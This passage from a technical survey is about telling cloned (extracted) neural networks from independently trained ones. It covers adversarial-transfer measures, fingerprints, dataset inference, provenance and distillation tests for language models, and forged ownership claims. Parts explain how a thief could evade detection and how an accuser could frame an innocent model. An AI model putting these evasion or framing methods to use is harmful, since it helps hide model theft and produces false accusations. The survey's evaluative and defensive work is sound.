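Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, turned this idea into a measure of how alike two classifiers are. They considered two alternatives. Counting the pictures that two models label differently misses any part of the border that lies between the pictures. Measuring how far each picture is from each model's nearest border can give equal distances for borders that lie in different directions. Hwang and colleagues instead make adversarial examples on each model and try them on the other:

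$$s(f,g) = \frac{1}{2|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left(\mathbb{1}[\hat f(x_g) \ne y] + \mathbb{1}[\hat g(x_f) \ne y]\right)$$

Here $X$ is the set of pictures that both models classify correctly before they are altered, $y$ is the correct label, and $x_f$ and $x_g$ are versions of the picture altered to fool $f$ and $g$ respectively. Each term in the sum is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The published measure is the logarithm of this share as a percentage. Two identical models score the maximum if the attack always works.

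Hwang and colleagues applied a similarity score based on adversarial-example transfer to 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%. The score depended most on the basic type of network, then on the design of its input layer. This suggests that transfer reflects real similarities, but it also means a clone with the target's architecture would tend to score higher even before it copied anything. Hwang and colleagues left out models trained by distillation, so their results don't show how much a model's score rises when it learns from another model's answers.

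Averaging the transfer rates in the two directions gives a convenient single number for each pair of models, but the average is 40% whether both rates are 40% or one is 78% and the other 2%. For a clone, it is better to report the rates separately, because examples made on the clone test whether the target shares the clone's weaknesses, while examples made on the target test whether the clone shares the target's.

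### What the rate counts

*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that researchers still lack consistent, fair ways to compare transfer. Even the definition varies. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label $t$ in advance, and only that label counts. (The word "targeted" refers to the label, and has nothing to do with the target model.) If $x'$ is a picture altered to fool the clone, the two rates on the target $f$ are

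$$T_{\text{untargeted}} = \Pr\left[\hat f(x') \ne y\right] \qquad T_{\text{targeted}} = \Pr\left[\hat f(x') = t\right]$$

Both rates also depend on which pictures the experimenter counts. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 test pictures. Before the attack, the target classifies 900 correctly and the clone 850, including 800 that both classify correctly. After the attack, the target misclassifies 600 of the 1,000, including 450 of those 800. The clone misclassifies 600 of the 800, and the target also misclassifies 420 of those 600.

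| Pictures counted | Number | Target wrong after the attack | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Both models right at first | 800 | 450 | 56% |
| Both right at first, and the attack fooled the clone | 600 | 420 | 70% |

The 60% includes pictures that the target already got wrong before the attack. The 56% leaves these out but includes pictures on which the attack failed to fool even the clone. Of the examples that fool the clone, 70% also fool the target, which is the transfer rate in the strict sense.

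Published studies calculate transfer rates over three different sets of pictures. Wang, Ge and colleagues count every altered picture. Li and colleagues count only pictures that every target classified correctly before they were altered. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* counts only examples that fool the source model. All its source models classified the original pictures correctly, but some of the other target models may not have.

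Whether to count all examples or only those that worked on the source model matters most when an attack often fails on that model. In one of Wang, Ge and colleagues' tests, a targeted attack called IDAA produced the chosen label on 34.3% of pictures for the source model, ResNet-50, and 19.4% for VGG-16. Another attack, SU, produced it on 100% for ResNet-50 and 6.2% for VGG-16. Counting only the examples that worked on ResNet-50 would leave SU's transfer rate at 6.2% but could raise IDAA's to as much as 57% ($19.4/34.3$).

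When judging a clone, it makes sense to count only the examples that fool it, because an example that hasn't crossed the clone's decision boundary can't show whether the target's boundary is in the same place. But each clone is then judged on a different set of pictures. If a clone is hard to fool, the pictures left may be ones on which almost any model is easy to fool. Reporting the number of pictures at each stage lets readers calculate all three rates.

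### What else changes the rate

The size of the allowed change may affect transfer more than the quality of the clone does. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed cloning research and found 12 papers that reported transfer, with maximum changes from 0.01 to 0.9. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.01 is less than three levels out of 255 and 0.9 is about 230. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and even two models with nothing in common would get most of them wrong. Oliynyk and colleagues consider transfer a valid measure of similarity near the border between classes, but conclude that the published scores can't be used to compare cloning attacks.

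The attack method can matter even more than it did in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Wang, Ge and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the source, with a limit of 16 levels, to attack a vision transformer. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate, whereas a convolutional network like ResNet-50 scans for local patterns. They found that a basic attack called I-FGSM fooled the transformer on 7.5% of pictures, while OPS, a recent attack that uses random transformations and perturbations, fooled it on 90.6%.

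A simple attack is probably better than OPS for judging a clone. OPS is the better choice for breaking into a system, but attacks of this kind look for changes that fool many models, which makes them poor at showing what two particular models have in common. A common simple attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly alters a picture in the direction that most increases the source model's error, while keeping the total change within the limit. Hwang and colleagues found that similarity scores from PGD correlated strongly with those from several other attacks, so the choice of attack may affect the ranking of models less than it affects the rates.

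Unrelated models with similar architectures often share weaknesses. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* reports how often PGD examples transferred between models that were not clones of each other. Examples made on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, 49.04% of the time, but fooled ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, only 2.34% of the time. Examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled a smaller version of that network 57.58% of the time and ResNet-50 10.20% of the time.

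A shared architecture isn't enough for high transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. With perturbations limited to four levels, PGD examples made on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one on 0.4% of pictures, and those made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%.

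Adversarial training may also produce source models whose examples fool most other models. With a limit of 16 levels, PGD examples made on an adversarially trained Swin-B transformer fooled four ordinary classifiers on an average of 78.5% of pictures. Those made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other classifiers on an average of 6.2%. The two source models also differ in architecture, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from adversarial training.

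*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares defended CIFAR-10 classifiers and finds no consistent link between how well a source model resists attack and how well its adversarial examples transfer. The correlations range from −0.5 to 0.5, but with only ten models, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance. The comparison also leaves out undefended source models, so it doesn't contradict the Swin-B result.

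Shared training data probably increases transfer, but the large benchmarks can't show by how much, because all the models they test were trained on ImageNet. Shared data matters for clones because an attacker may query the target with the same pictures the target was trained on. The clone then shares those pictures with the target, but so does any independent model trained on the same public dataset.

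Preprocessing has a smaller effect. Before classifying a picture, a deployed model usually resizes it and often crops it, which can weaken an adversarial alteration. Li and colleagues tested this with I-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50. The targets averaged 86.16% accuracy on these examples without their usual preprocessing and 87.79% with it, so the share of successful attacks fell from 13.84% to 12.21%, or by about an eighth. An experimenter who skipped preprocessing for only some targets could mistake the resulting gap for a difference in resemblance.

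Some targets are also easier to fool than others. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* includes spiking neural networks, which pass on brief pulses instead of continuous values. PGD examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled a spiking network converted from a convolutional ResNet-34 57.32% of the time, almost exactly as often as they fooled the smaller version of ViT-B/16. The two are unlikely to be equally similar to ViT-B/16. The spiking network is probably easier to fool, and it may have misclassified some of the images even before the attack.

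### Benchmarks since 2023

Li and colleagues built TA-Bench in 2023 to compare transfer attacks under equal conditions. It covers more than 30 attack methods and 25 classifiers, and usually limits the change to each pixel to eight intensity levels. Every target classifies all 5,000 of its ImageNet pictures correctly before the attack, so existing errors don't count as successful attacks. But each additional target can disqualify more pictures, leaving those that are easy for every model. Li and colleagues therefore report each target's accuracy after the attack instead of a success rate, which makes it easier to add models later.

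*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, from the same year, proposes three stricter tests because earlier studies had overestimated transfer. One attacks the average of all the targets' outputs, another counts how many targets each example fools, and the strictest requires an example to fool every target, which no example in the study did.

The most informative examples for judging a clone fool the clone, the target and few other models. An example that fooled every model would be useless for this purpose, although it would be ideal for an attacker. The benchmark counts how many models each example fools in order to reward general attacks, but the same counts could help an experimenter find examples that fool only a few models.

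By February 2026, the best attacks had become much more general. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' tests on eight ordinary classifiers and five defended ones, an attack called OPS succeeded on 91.2% of pictures on average. Targeted attacks, which try to produce a chosen label, succeeded less often, but even these could transfer well between unrelated models. One called L2T, which used only ResNet-50 to make its examples, produced the chosen label on 41.5% of pictures for a vision transformer and 93.6% for Visformer, another transformer.

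Wang, Zheng and colleagues argued in July 2026 that the usual test, an untargeted attack with a limit of 16 levels, exaggerates how similar models are. A change that large may damage the picture's content and lower the accuracy of many models at once. They propose an untargeted attack with a limit of four levels as the main test. They also recommend running targeted attacks, comparing ordinary and adversarially trained models of the same architecture, and using only pictures that every model classifies correctly before the attack.

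The table shows results for four of the seven attacks tested on ordinary classifiers. All the examples were made on ResNet-50, and the rates are averages over three other networks on 500 pictures.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16 levels | Untargeted, 4 levels | Targeted, 16 levels | Targeted, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
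| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

With the smaller limit, the strongest attack's success rate against the other networks fell from 71.9% to 14.3%, although it still fooled ResNet-50 itself on 96.4% of pictures. Less damage to the picture may explain part of the drop, but it can't explain all of it. PGD was also allowed to change every value by 16 levels and fooled the other networks only 6.2% of the time, so a change of that size confuses them only if it is in the right direction. The smaller limit may also keep the examples from reaching the other networks' decision boundaries.

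Some of the low targeted rates are hard to interpret because the attack barely worked on its source model. AWT made ResNet-50 give the chosen label on 13.6% of pictures with the larger limit and on none with the smaller one. Its 0.0% transfer rate with the smaller limit is no evidence that the models differ, because there were no successful examples to transfer.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues consider the targeted test with four levels too strict because almost every attack scores zero. That objection is reasonable for comparing attacks, but the strictness is useful for judging a clone. Unrelated models almost never pass the test, so even a 10% pass rate would be strong evidence of resemblance. None of the study's source models was a clone, so it is unknown whether a good clone would reach 10%.

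### Control targets and specific transfer

Stricter tests reduce the transfer between unrelated models but rarely eliminate it. The experimenter can measure what remains by trying the clone's examples on control targets, which are models that perform the same task, have no connection with the target, and were never queried by the attacker. The control model used as an alternative source serves a different purpose, which is to measure how well an attack works without a clone.

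If $T(g \to f)$ is the transfer rate from the clone to the target, and $h_1, \dots, h_m$ are the control targets, then

$$\text{Specific transfer} = T(g \to f) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} T(g \to h_j)$$

Suppose a clone's adversarial examples fool the target on 70% of pictures and five control targets on 58%, 62%, 65%, 68% and 72%. The controls average 65%, so the specific transfer is only 5 points. The examples also fool one control more often than the target, although the clone never learned from that control. The 70% is therefore almost no evidence that the clone resembles the target.

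Using more pictures wouldn't change this conclusion, because independent models in this example vary by about 5 points anyway. With 1,000 pictures, the margin of error for the difference between two such rates is about 4 points, so a 5-point gap between the target and a single control at 65% may mean that the target really is slightly easier to fool than that control. To find out whether the target is unusual, the experimenter needs more control targets.

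A lower transfer rate can be much better evidence of resemblance. Suppose the experimenter repeats the test on the same clone using PGD with a limit of four levels. The examples now fool the target on 30% of pictures and the five controls on 4% to 8%, with an average of 6%. The specific transfer is 24 points, and no control comes close to the target's rate. The clone's resemblance to the target is easier to detect with this weaker attack because the attack rarely fools the controls.

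Control targets have to be comparable with the target, or specific transfer will reflect differences unrelated to cloning. With DenseNet-121 as the target and ViT-B/16 as the only control, PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 would have given a specific transfer of 46.7 points ($49.04 - 2.34$), even though the ResNet-50 was not cloned from DenseNet-121. The controls should match the target in architecture, training data, preprocessing, accuracy and any adversarial training. If the target started from public pretrained weights, the controls should start from the same weights. A researcher who trained the target can train such controls by changing only the random choices made in training, but someone testing a commercial service may have to guess most of these details.

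A target that is more fragile than its controls will also have a high specific transfer, whatever the source model. To correct for this, the experimenter can run the attack from the control model as well, as in these invented results:

| Source model | Target fooled | Control targets fooled, on average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Control model | 62% | 60% | 2 points |

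The control model never learned from the target's answers, so the 2 points suggest that this target is slightly easier to fool than the others. Subtracting them leaves 3 points that may come from copying. The clone's examples also fool the control targets more often than the control model's do (65% versus 60%), so the clone seems to be a somewhat better source of examples in general. Someone who compared the two source models only on the target would have attributed all 8 points to resemblance.

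### Can a good clone show low transfer?

Even an exact copy can have a low transfer rate if the target is hard to fool. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B directly, using PGD with a limit of four levels, and fooled it on only 14.2% of pictures. An exact copy would produce the same examples, so its transfer rate would be 14.2% over all the pictures, or 100% if only the examples that fooled the copy were counted.

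Wang, Zheng and colleagues allow for how hard the target is to fool by dividing the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the target. Examples made on their adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled the ConvNeXt-B on 1.4% of pictures, compared with 14.2% for a direct attack, which gives a normalised rate of about 0.10. An exact copy would score 1. The calculation needs the target's parameters, so the target's owner or a researcher can do it, but an ordinary attacker cannot.

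Low transfer can also reveal a real difference that fidelity does not show. The ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks agreed on all 500 test pictures, because Wang, Zheng and colleagues had kept only pictures that every model classified correctly, but transfer between the two was 0.4% in one direction and 5.6% in the other. A thief could use a clone like this to classify ordinary pictures, but it would be of little use for preparing adversarial examples against the target.

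A target that gives inconsistent answers can cause a similar problem. In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, Moshruba and Parsa (2026) used four attacks on three picture datasets to clone ordinary networks and spiking networks with the same convolutional layers. Their spiking networks turn each pixel into a random series of pulses, so the same picture can receive different labels from one query to the next. The attacker saw only labels and had 102,400 queries.

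In 10 of the 12 combinations of attack and dataset, clones of the spiking network agreed with their target on test pictures about as often as clones of the ordinary network, or more often. But targeted adversarial examples transferred to the spiking network 54% less often on average. A targeted example transfers only if the clone has learned which class lies across each part of the decision boundary, and the spiking network's labels are least reliable near that boundary.

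The researchers then changed one of the attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so that the attacker sent each picture five times and trained the clone on the most frequent label. This left enough queries for only 20,480 different pictures, but targeted transfer rose to the level of the ordinary network. The final test still used a single reply for each picture, so the improvement came from a better clone. At least on this dataset, transfer had been low earlier because the clone had copied the decision boundary poorly.

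Inconsistent answers can also make untargeted transfer look too high. Moshruba and Parsa count an untargeted attack as successful if the target's label for the altered picture differs from its label for the original. On CIFAR-10, their spiking network gave its most frequent label for a test picture only about 81% of the time on average. If an attacker sent the network the same unaltered picture twice, the two labels would differ between 19% and 35% of the time, depending on how the inconsistency was spread over pictures and classes. Each difference would count as a successful attack. Before trying any adversarial examples, an experimenter can measure this false transfer rate by sending unaltered pictures to the target twice.

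## Tests that tell a clone from an independently trained model

Fidelity and specific transfer (how much more often a clone's adversarial examples fool the target than they fool comparable models) are matters of degree. But a company that suspects a competitor of copying its model wants a yes-or-no answer about whether the competitor's model (the suspect) learned from the target.

Researchers usually frame the question of whether a suspect model is a clone as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independently trained. The tester computes a score, such as the share of chosen inputs on which the suspect gives the target's label, and rejects the null if the score exceeds a threshold. A false positive occurs when the tester labels an independent model a clone, and a false negative when the tester fails to detect a clone. To estimate the rates of both errors, the tester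 runs the test on models known to be independent and on known clones. Raising the threshold makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common.

### How many independent models a test needs

Suppose a tester tries ten independent models and the test flags none of them. The observed false-positive rate is 0%, but a test that wrongly flags one independent model in ten would get through this trial 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). With no false positives among $n$ models, the highest rate $p$ that we can't rule out with 95% confidence is given by

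$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a test flags none of ten independently trained models as clones, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. To claim a rate below 1% at the same confidence, the tester needs 299 independently trained models and no false positives among them.

Testers also commonly set the threshold from the scores of independent models, for example at the highest score among ten of them. If an eleventh independent model comes from the same population, each of the eleven is equally likely to score highest, so the new one has a 9% chance of exceeding the threshold. Reducing this to 1% takes 99 models. A tester could instead fit a curve to the ten scores and extrapolate, but then the 1% depends on the curve's shape where there is no data. The models should also be as varied as real suspects, since testing 300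 networks with the same architecture is little help in predicting how the test treats a different one.

Even a 1% false-positive rate can be too high when clones are rare. Suppose a company scans 10,000 models, of which 100 are clones, using a test with a 1% false-positive rate and a 10% false-negative rate. The test flags 90 clones and 99 independent models, so more than half of the accusations are false.

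### Fingerprints made of adversarial examples

A fingerprint is a set of inputs on which clones tend to give the target's answers and independent models don't. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) uses points close to the target's decision boundary, together with the labels the target gives them. Independent models rarely have their boundaries in exactly the same place, so matching labels on these points suggest copying.

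A clone trained from scratch doesn't reproduce the boundary exactly either. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, therefore looked for inputs that survive cloning. They call an adversarial example conferrable if it transfers from the target to its clones, with the same wrong label, but not to independent models. Their method works as follows:

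1. Train 18 clones on the target's labels and 18 independent models on the true labels.
2. Take an ordinary picture and alter it, within a fixed limit, so that the target and the clones give it the same wrong label while the independent models don't.
3. Calculate the picture's conferrability, and keep it only if the score is at least 0.95.
4. Send the pictures that remain to the suspect and count how often it gives the target's label.

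If $T_{\text{clones}}$ and $T_{\text{indep}}$ are the shares of clones and independent models that give the wrong label, the conferrability score is

$$C = T_{\text{clones}} \times (1 - T_{\text{indep}})$$

A picture that works on 17 of the 18 clones and 3 of the 18 independent models scores 0.79. A picture reaches 0.95 only if it works on every clone and no independent model, because a single exception lowers the score to 0.944.

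On CIFAR-10, the fingerprint from Lukas and colleagues separated retrained clones from independent models perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen clone scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model, so guessing gives 0.5. The fingerprint also worked when clones were fine-tuned (trained further on new data), had some weights removed, or used a different architecture from the target.

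The test failed when the attacker trained the clone from scratch to resist adversarial examples. It also failed when the attacker had CIFAR-10 images and started from a network pretrained on shrunken ImageNet images. The second failure is more worrying because many attackers would start from pretrained weights anyway, even if they weren't trying to hide the copying.

The tester needs new independent models to estimate the false-positive rate, because the method has discarded every picture that worked on any of the original 18. Lukas and colleagues hypothesize that conferrable examples will behave the same way on unseen models. An AUC of 1.0 supports this for the models they tested, but the number of independent models limits how low a false-positive rate it can support.

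### Dataset inference

In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) test a suspect model for traces of the target's training data. A network usually places the pictures it was trained on further from its decision boundary than new ones, and a clone may inherit some of this extra distance through the target's answers. The owner measures the distances in the suspect model for some private training pictures and some public ones. If the suspect returns only labels, the owner can estimate each distance by changing the picture step by step until the label changes.

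A small model trained on the target's distances turns each of the suspect's distances into a score for how likely the picture is to be training data. The owner then tests whether the private pictures score higher on average than the public ones. If they do, the owner concludes that the suspect was stolen. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Maini and colleagues report more than 99% confidence with as few as 50 private pictures.

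Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* that dataset inference also classifies independently trained models as clones if their training data come from the same distribution as the target's. The target's owner can make such errors rare only by revealing many private examples, which may be unacceptable if those examples are patient records.

The test rejects, with 99% confidence, the hypothesis that the suspect treats the private and public pictures alike. The hypothesis that matters is that the suspect was trained independently, and an independent model might also treat the pictures differently, for example because the private ones happen to be easier or more typical of its own training data. The test also counts two models as stolen from each other if their developers trained on the same public dataset, even though neither developer has queried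 the other's model.

### False ownership claims

The discussion so far assumes an honest owner. In a real dispute, the owner is the accuser, supplies the test inputs and benefits from a positive result. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that such an accuser can incriminate an independently trained model.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 ownership tests, 5 of them fingerprinting methods (including dataset inference) and 11 watermarks. To watermark a model, the owner usually trains it to give wrong labels on a secret set of inputs, hoping that clones will learn the same wrong labels. In most of the tests, the accuser deposits some inputs and their expected labels, and a judge later sends the inputs to the suspect model. If the share of expected labels exceeds a threshold, the judge rules that the suspect is stolen. Liu and colleagues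 made the accuser's task harder by requiring the deposit to be timestamped before the suspect existed, so the accuser couldn't choose inputs by trying them on the suspect.

A dishonest accuser can make an independently trained model look like a clone by using adversarial examples that transfer to almost any model. The test by Lukas and colleagues requires a fingerprint made of examples that don't fool independent models. The accuser instead trains several independent models and deposits examples that fool all of them. These examples usually also fool a model that a competitor later trains for the same task. Against dataset inference, the accuser alters the "private" pictures so that they lie unusually far from any competent model's decision boundary.

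Liu and colleagues tried this on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for ten ImageNet classes, and on Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face-analysis service. In the results below, the accuser's model had a different architecture from the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet suspects and was trained on separate data. The accuser used 100 inputs and could change each colour value by up to 16 levels. The fingerprint scores are the share of expected labels, and the dataset inference scores are a normalised measure of the difference between private and public pictures.

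| Test | Data | Highest independent model, honest inputs | Lowest clone, honest inputs | Independent suspect, dishonest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conferrable fingerprint | CIFAR-10 | 28.0% | 87.0% | 94.3% |
| Conferrable fingerprint | ImageNet | 14.0% | 46.0% | 72.6% |
| Conferrable fingerprint | Faces (Rekognition) | 21.0% | 36.0% | 68.4% |
| Dataset inference | CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 72.8% | 100% |
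| Dataset inference | ImageNet | 76.5% | 62.6% | 100% |
| Dataset inference | Faces (Rekognition) | 20.0% | 8.2% | 99.9% |

With honest inputs, the fingerprint separates independent models from clones by a wide gap. With dataset inference, at least one independent model scored higher than at least one clone on each of the three datasets, so no threshold could separate the two groups. The clones in this comparison were unusually close copies, made by fine-tuning the target itself on its own answers.

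With dishonest inputs, the independently trained model scored higher than the lowest-scoring clone in every row. The manipulation raised Rekognition's dataset-inference score from 0% to 99.9%. When the judge set the threshold midway between the scores of independent models and clones, the accuser defeated all six tests that Liu and colleagues tried. One watermark resisted the attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet if the judge required a perfect score, but a thief could then avoid detection by changing a single answer.

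The attack takes little compute. On CIFAR-10, making the inputs took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and training the ten helper models took about three hours. The accuser didn't need a very accurate model either, since one with 75.0% accuracy was enough to beat the midway thresholds against a suspect with 86.3%.

This is the same problem as tuning an attack on the target. An accuser who keeps whichever inputs fool independent models hasn't shown that the suspect is a clone, because the accuser benefits from the result and chose the inputs to produce it. A false-positive rate measured on honestly chosen inputs doesn't apply to these. Here the accuser didn't need feedback from the suspect, because similar models were a good enough substitute.

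### Taking the choice of inputs away from the accuser

The judge could train several independent models and run the accuser's inputs on them. If the test calls all of these stolen too, the judge should reject the claim. This is a sensible control, but it depends on a timestamp showing that the accuser chose the inputs before being able to query the suspect. Otherwise, the accuser could look for inputs that fool the suspect but not the judge's models. An accuser could also bring repeated disputes to learn about the judge's models, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of disputes or making them expensive.

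A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the procedure is less promising. It can't show how the accuser picked the inputs for a watermark, and for a fingerprint it would have to cover the target's entire training, which would take far too much computation.

Alternatively, the judge could generate the inputs. A fingerprint requires this only when a dispute arises, but a watermark requires it for every model before release. Judge-generated inputs don't fix dataset inference, because the accuser can alter the training data in advance.

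Developers could also train their models to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the false claim's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and made training 3 to 30 times slower. The accuser can respond with larger alterations, and developers who have done nothing wrong would have to accept the lower accuracy and slower training.

*FIT-Print* (2025) reports successful false claims against three fingerprinting methods and proposes a targeted fingerprint, which requires a particular output pattern. Requiring a particular wrong label doesn't by itself prevent false claims. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test of a watermark that requires one, the false claim scored 69.3%, higher than the lowest-scoring clone at 64.0%.

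### Tests for language models

Recent tests for language models differ mainly in their null hypotheses. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test of whether a suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a particular published model, its parent. Unlike a clone, which learns only from the target's answers, a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's weights.

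The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and several control models, and compares the first token (a word or part of a word) that each produces. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect matches the possible parent no more often than it matches that control. The tester concludes that the suspect came from the possible parent only if the test rejects all of these null hypotheses. A correction for multiple testing keeps the chance of any false rejection at 5% or less.

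Nikolić and colleagues tried a test for whether one model was derived from another on two collections of models from the website Hugging Face, with 100 and 383 derived models. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the test's positive results were correct, and it missed 10–20% of the derived models. These figures don't give the false-positive rate for independent models, because the share of positive results that are correct depends on how many of the models are derived. Some of the errors may also be derived models matched to the wrong parent.

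In the larger collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of derived models found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of accusations that were correct from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, the test detects small but real differences in similarity between unrelated models. The 5% limit accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, but not for errors in the assumption that only a derived model would be more similar to the parent than to every control. That assumption depends on good controls, and with only four random ones, fewer than 10% of accusations in the larger collection were correct.

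Tests for distillation, where the suspect learned from another model's answers, have the same difficulty. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses about 200 prompts and compares the suspect's margin of similarity with a calibrated threshold instead of zero, because a model that isn't distilled can still have a margin that is negligible but statistically significant. It classifies a suspect as distilled only if two sets of prompts point to the same teacher.

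The paper's separate test for choosing among $K$ possible teachers has a weaker null: the leading candidate comes first on no more than $1/K$ of the prompts. With five candidates, coming first on 55 of 200 prompts would give a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null is true) below 0.01. But an independently trained model could also get such a p-value, because it could easily resemble one candidate more than the other four. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether score differences favour a suspected teacher, and a similar objection applies.

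*Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) comes closer to testing the null hypothesis that a model was trained independently. It trains both distilled and independent models, then scores how closely each follows the teacher's written reasoning. The scores separated the two groups completely, but as with image fingerprints, the claimed false-positive rate can be no more reliable than the sample of independent models used to estimate it.

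### Using known randomness

A test doesn't need hundreds of independent models if part of the target's training was random in a known way. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary. They compare the weights of two models, then shuffle the neurons of one and compare again. If the models started from independent random weights, their weights should be no more similar in the original order than in a shuffled one. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A faster version matches similar neurons across the two models and checks whether they appear in the same order in both.

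Among 21 models with the same architecture as Llama-7B, the faster version of the test gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. Comparing outputs worked less well. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its outputs differed more from Llama 2's than those of the first Llama, which was trained independently.

The shuffling test fails if a thief reorders the neurons after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that still works after reordering, but it has no mathematical guarantee. They checked it on 141 pairs of independently trained models, and its scores were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be.

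Both tests require the weights, and their null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. This is true of a clone trained from fresh random weights on the target's answers, so the tests should classify it as independent. They can therefore detect stolen weights but not cloning through queries.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the random order of the target's training data to test whether a suspect model descends from the target. Language models tend to remember examples from late in training better than earlier ones, so a suspect that assigns higher probability to the target's later examples than to its earlier ones probably descends from the target. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the target's randomised training run. The paper reports p-values of at most $10^{-8}$ for all but six of more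 than 40 fine-tuned models.

*Watermark Basins* (2026) uses a random secret key to slightly bias the teacher's choice of words. A model distilled from the teacher's text may pick up this bias, while for any other model the real key should rank no higher than unused keys. Across 100 keys and 65 combinations of undistilled models and sampling settings, the false-positive rates matched the intended ones. These 6,500 checks aren't independent, so they are weaker evidence about new kinds of model than 6,500 independent checks would be.

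### Shared ancestors, shared data and later training

Two companies may fine-tune the same public model without either copying the other. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish this from one company fine-tuning the other's model. A behavioural test can distinguish the two cases if its controls descend from the same public model. Suppose a suspect matches the target on 60% of prompts and unrelated controls on 30%. If it also matches other descendants of the public model on 58%, the 60% match is only weak evidence of copying. Nikolić and colleagues warn that controls descended from the target itself can hide a real derivation, so those should be excluded.

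Shared training data causes false positives in dataset inference but shouldn't affect tests based on starting weights. Zhu and colleagues trained two language models on the same data, with different starting weights and data orders, and applied four tests at four points in training. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about as many as we'd expect by chance. Tests that compare behaviour need independent models trained on the same data as the target.

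Fine-tuning a clone or a stolen model can erase the evidence and cause false negatives, though how much evidence survives depends on the test. Zhu and colleagues could still identify Llemma as a descendant of Llama 2 after fine-tuning on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 originally. In Nikolić and colleagues' collections, the true parent was the most similar model for 93% and 89% of the derived models, which limits how many the test can find. They assumed that nobody was trying to avoid detection, so the test would probably miss more models if a thief were trying to hide the theft.

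The tester should measure the false-negative rate on clones that have had the same kind of later training the suspect may have had. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of independently trained models, and misses 2% of untouched clones but 40% of fine-tuned ones. If the suspect had a 50% chance of being a clone before the test, a negative result lowers that chance to 2% if a clone would have been left untouched, but only to 29% if it would have been fine-tuned.

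## Measuring clones of language models

A language model writes a reply one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. The same question may therefore get different replies from the same model, so it is unclear what should count as a clone giving the same answer as its target.

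Suppose two exact copies of a model have a 95% chance of picking the same token at each step if they have matched so far. They would write the same 50-token reply only about 8% of the time ($0.95^{50}$), so a test that required identical text would give a perfect clone a fidelity of about 8%. Always picking the most probable token fixes this for exact copies. But a close but inexact clone may still pick a different token early on, and everything after that token can differ too.

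Different wordings can also mean the same thing. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are the same answer to a question about Australia, while "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character but describe a tenfold difference in dose. The experimenter therefore needs a rule for when two replies count as the same. The rule can compare final numbers for maths problems and results on the same test inputs for computer programs. For essays or advice, a person or another language model has to judge whether the replies match, and the judge's mistakes affect the measured fidelity.

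### Probabilities, answers and samples of text

An experimenter who can see both models' probabilities doesn't need to compare replies at all. If the target gives token $t$ the probability $f(t)$ and the clone gives it $g(t)$, a common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

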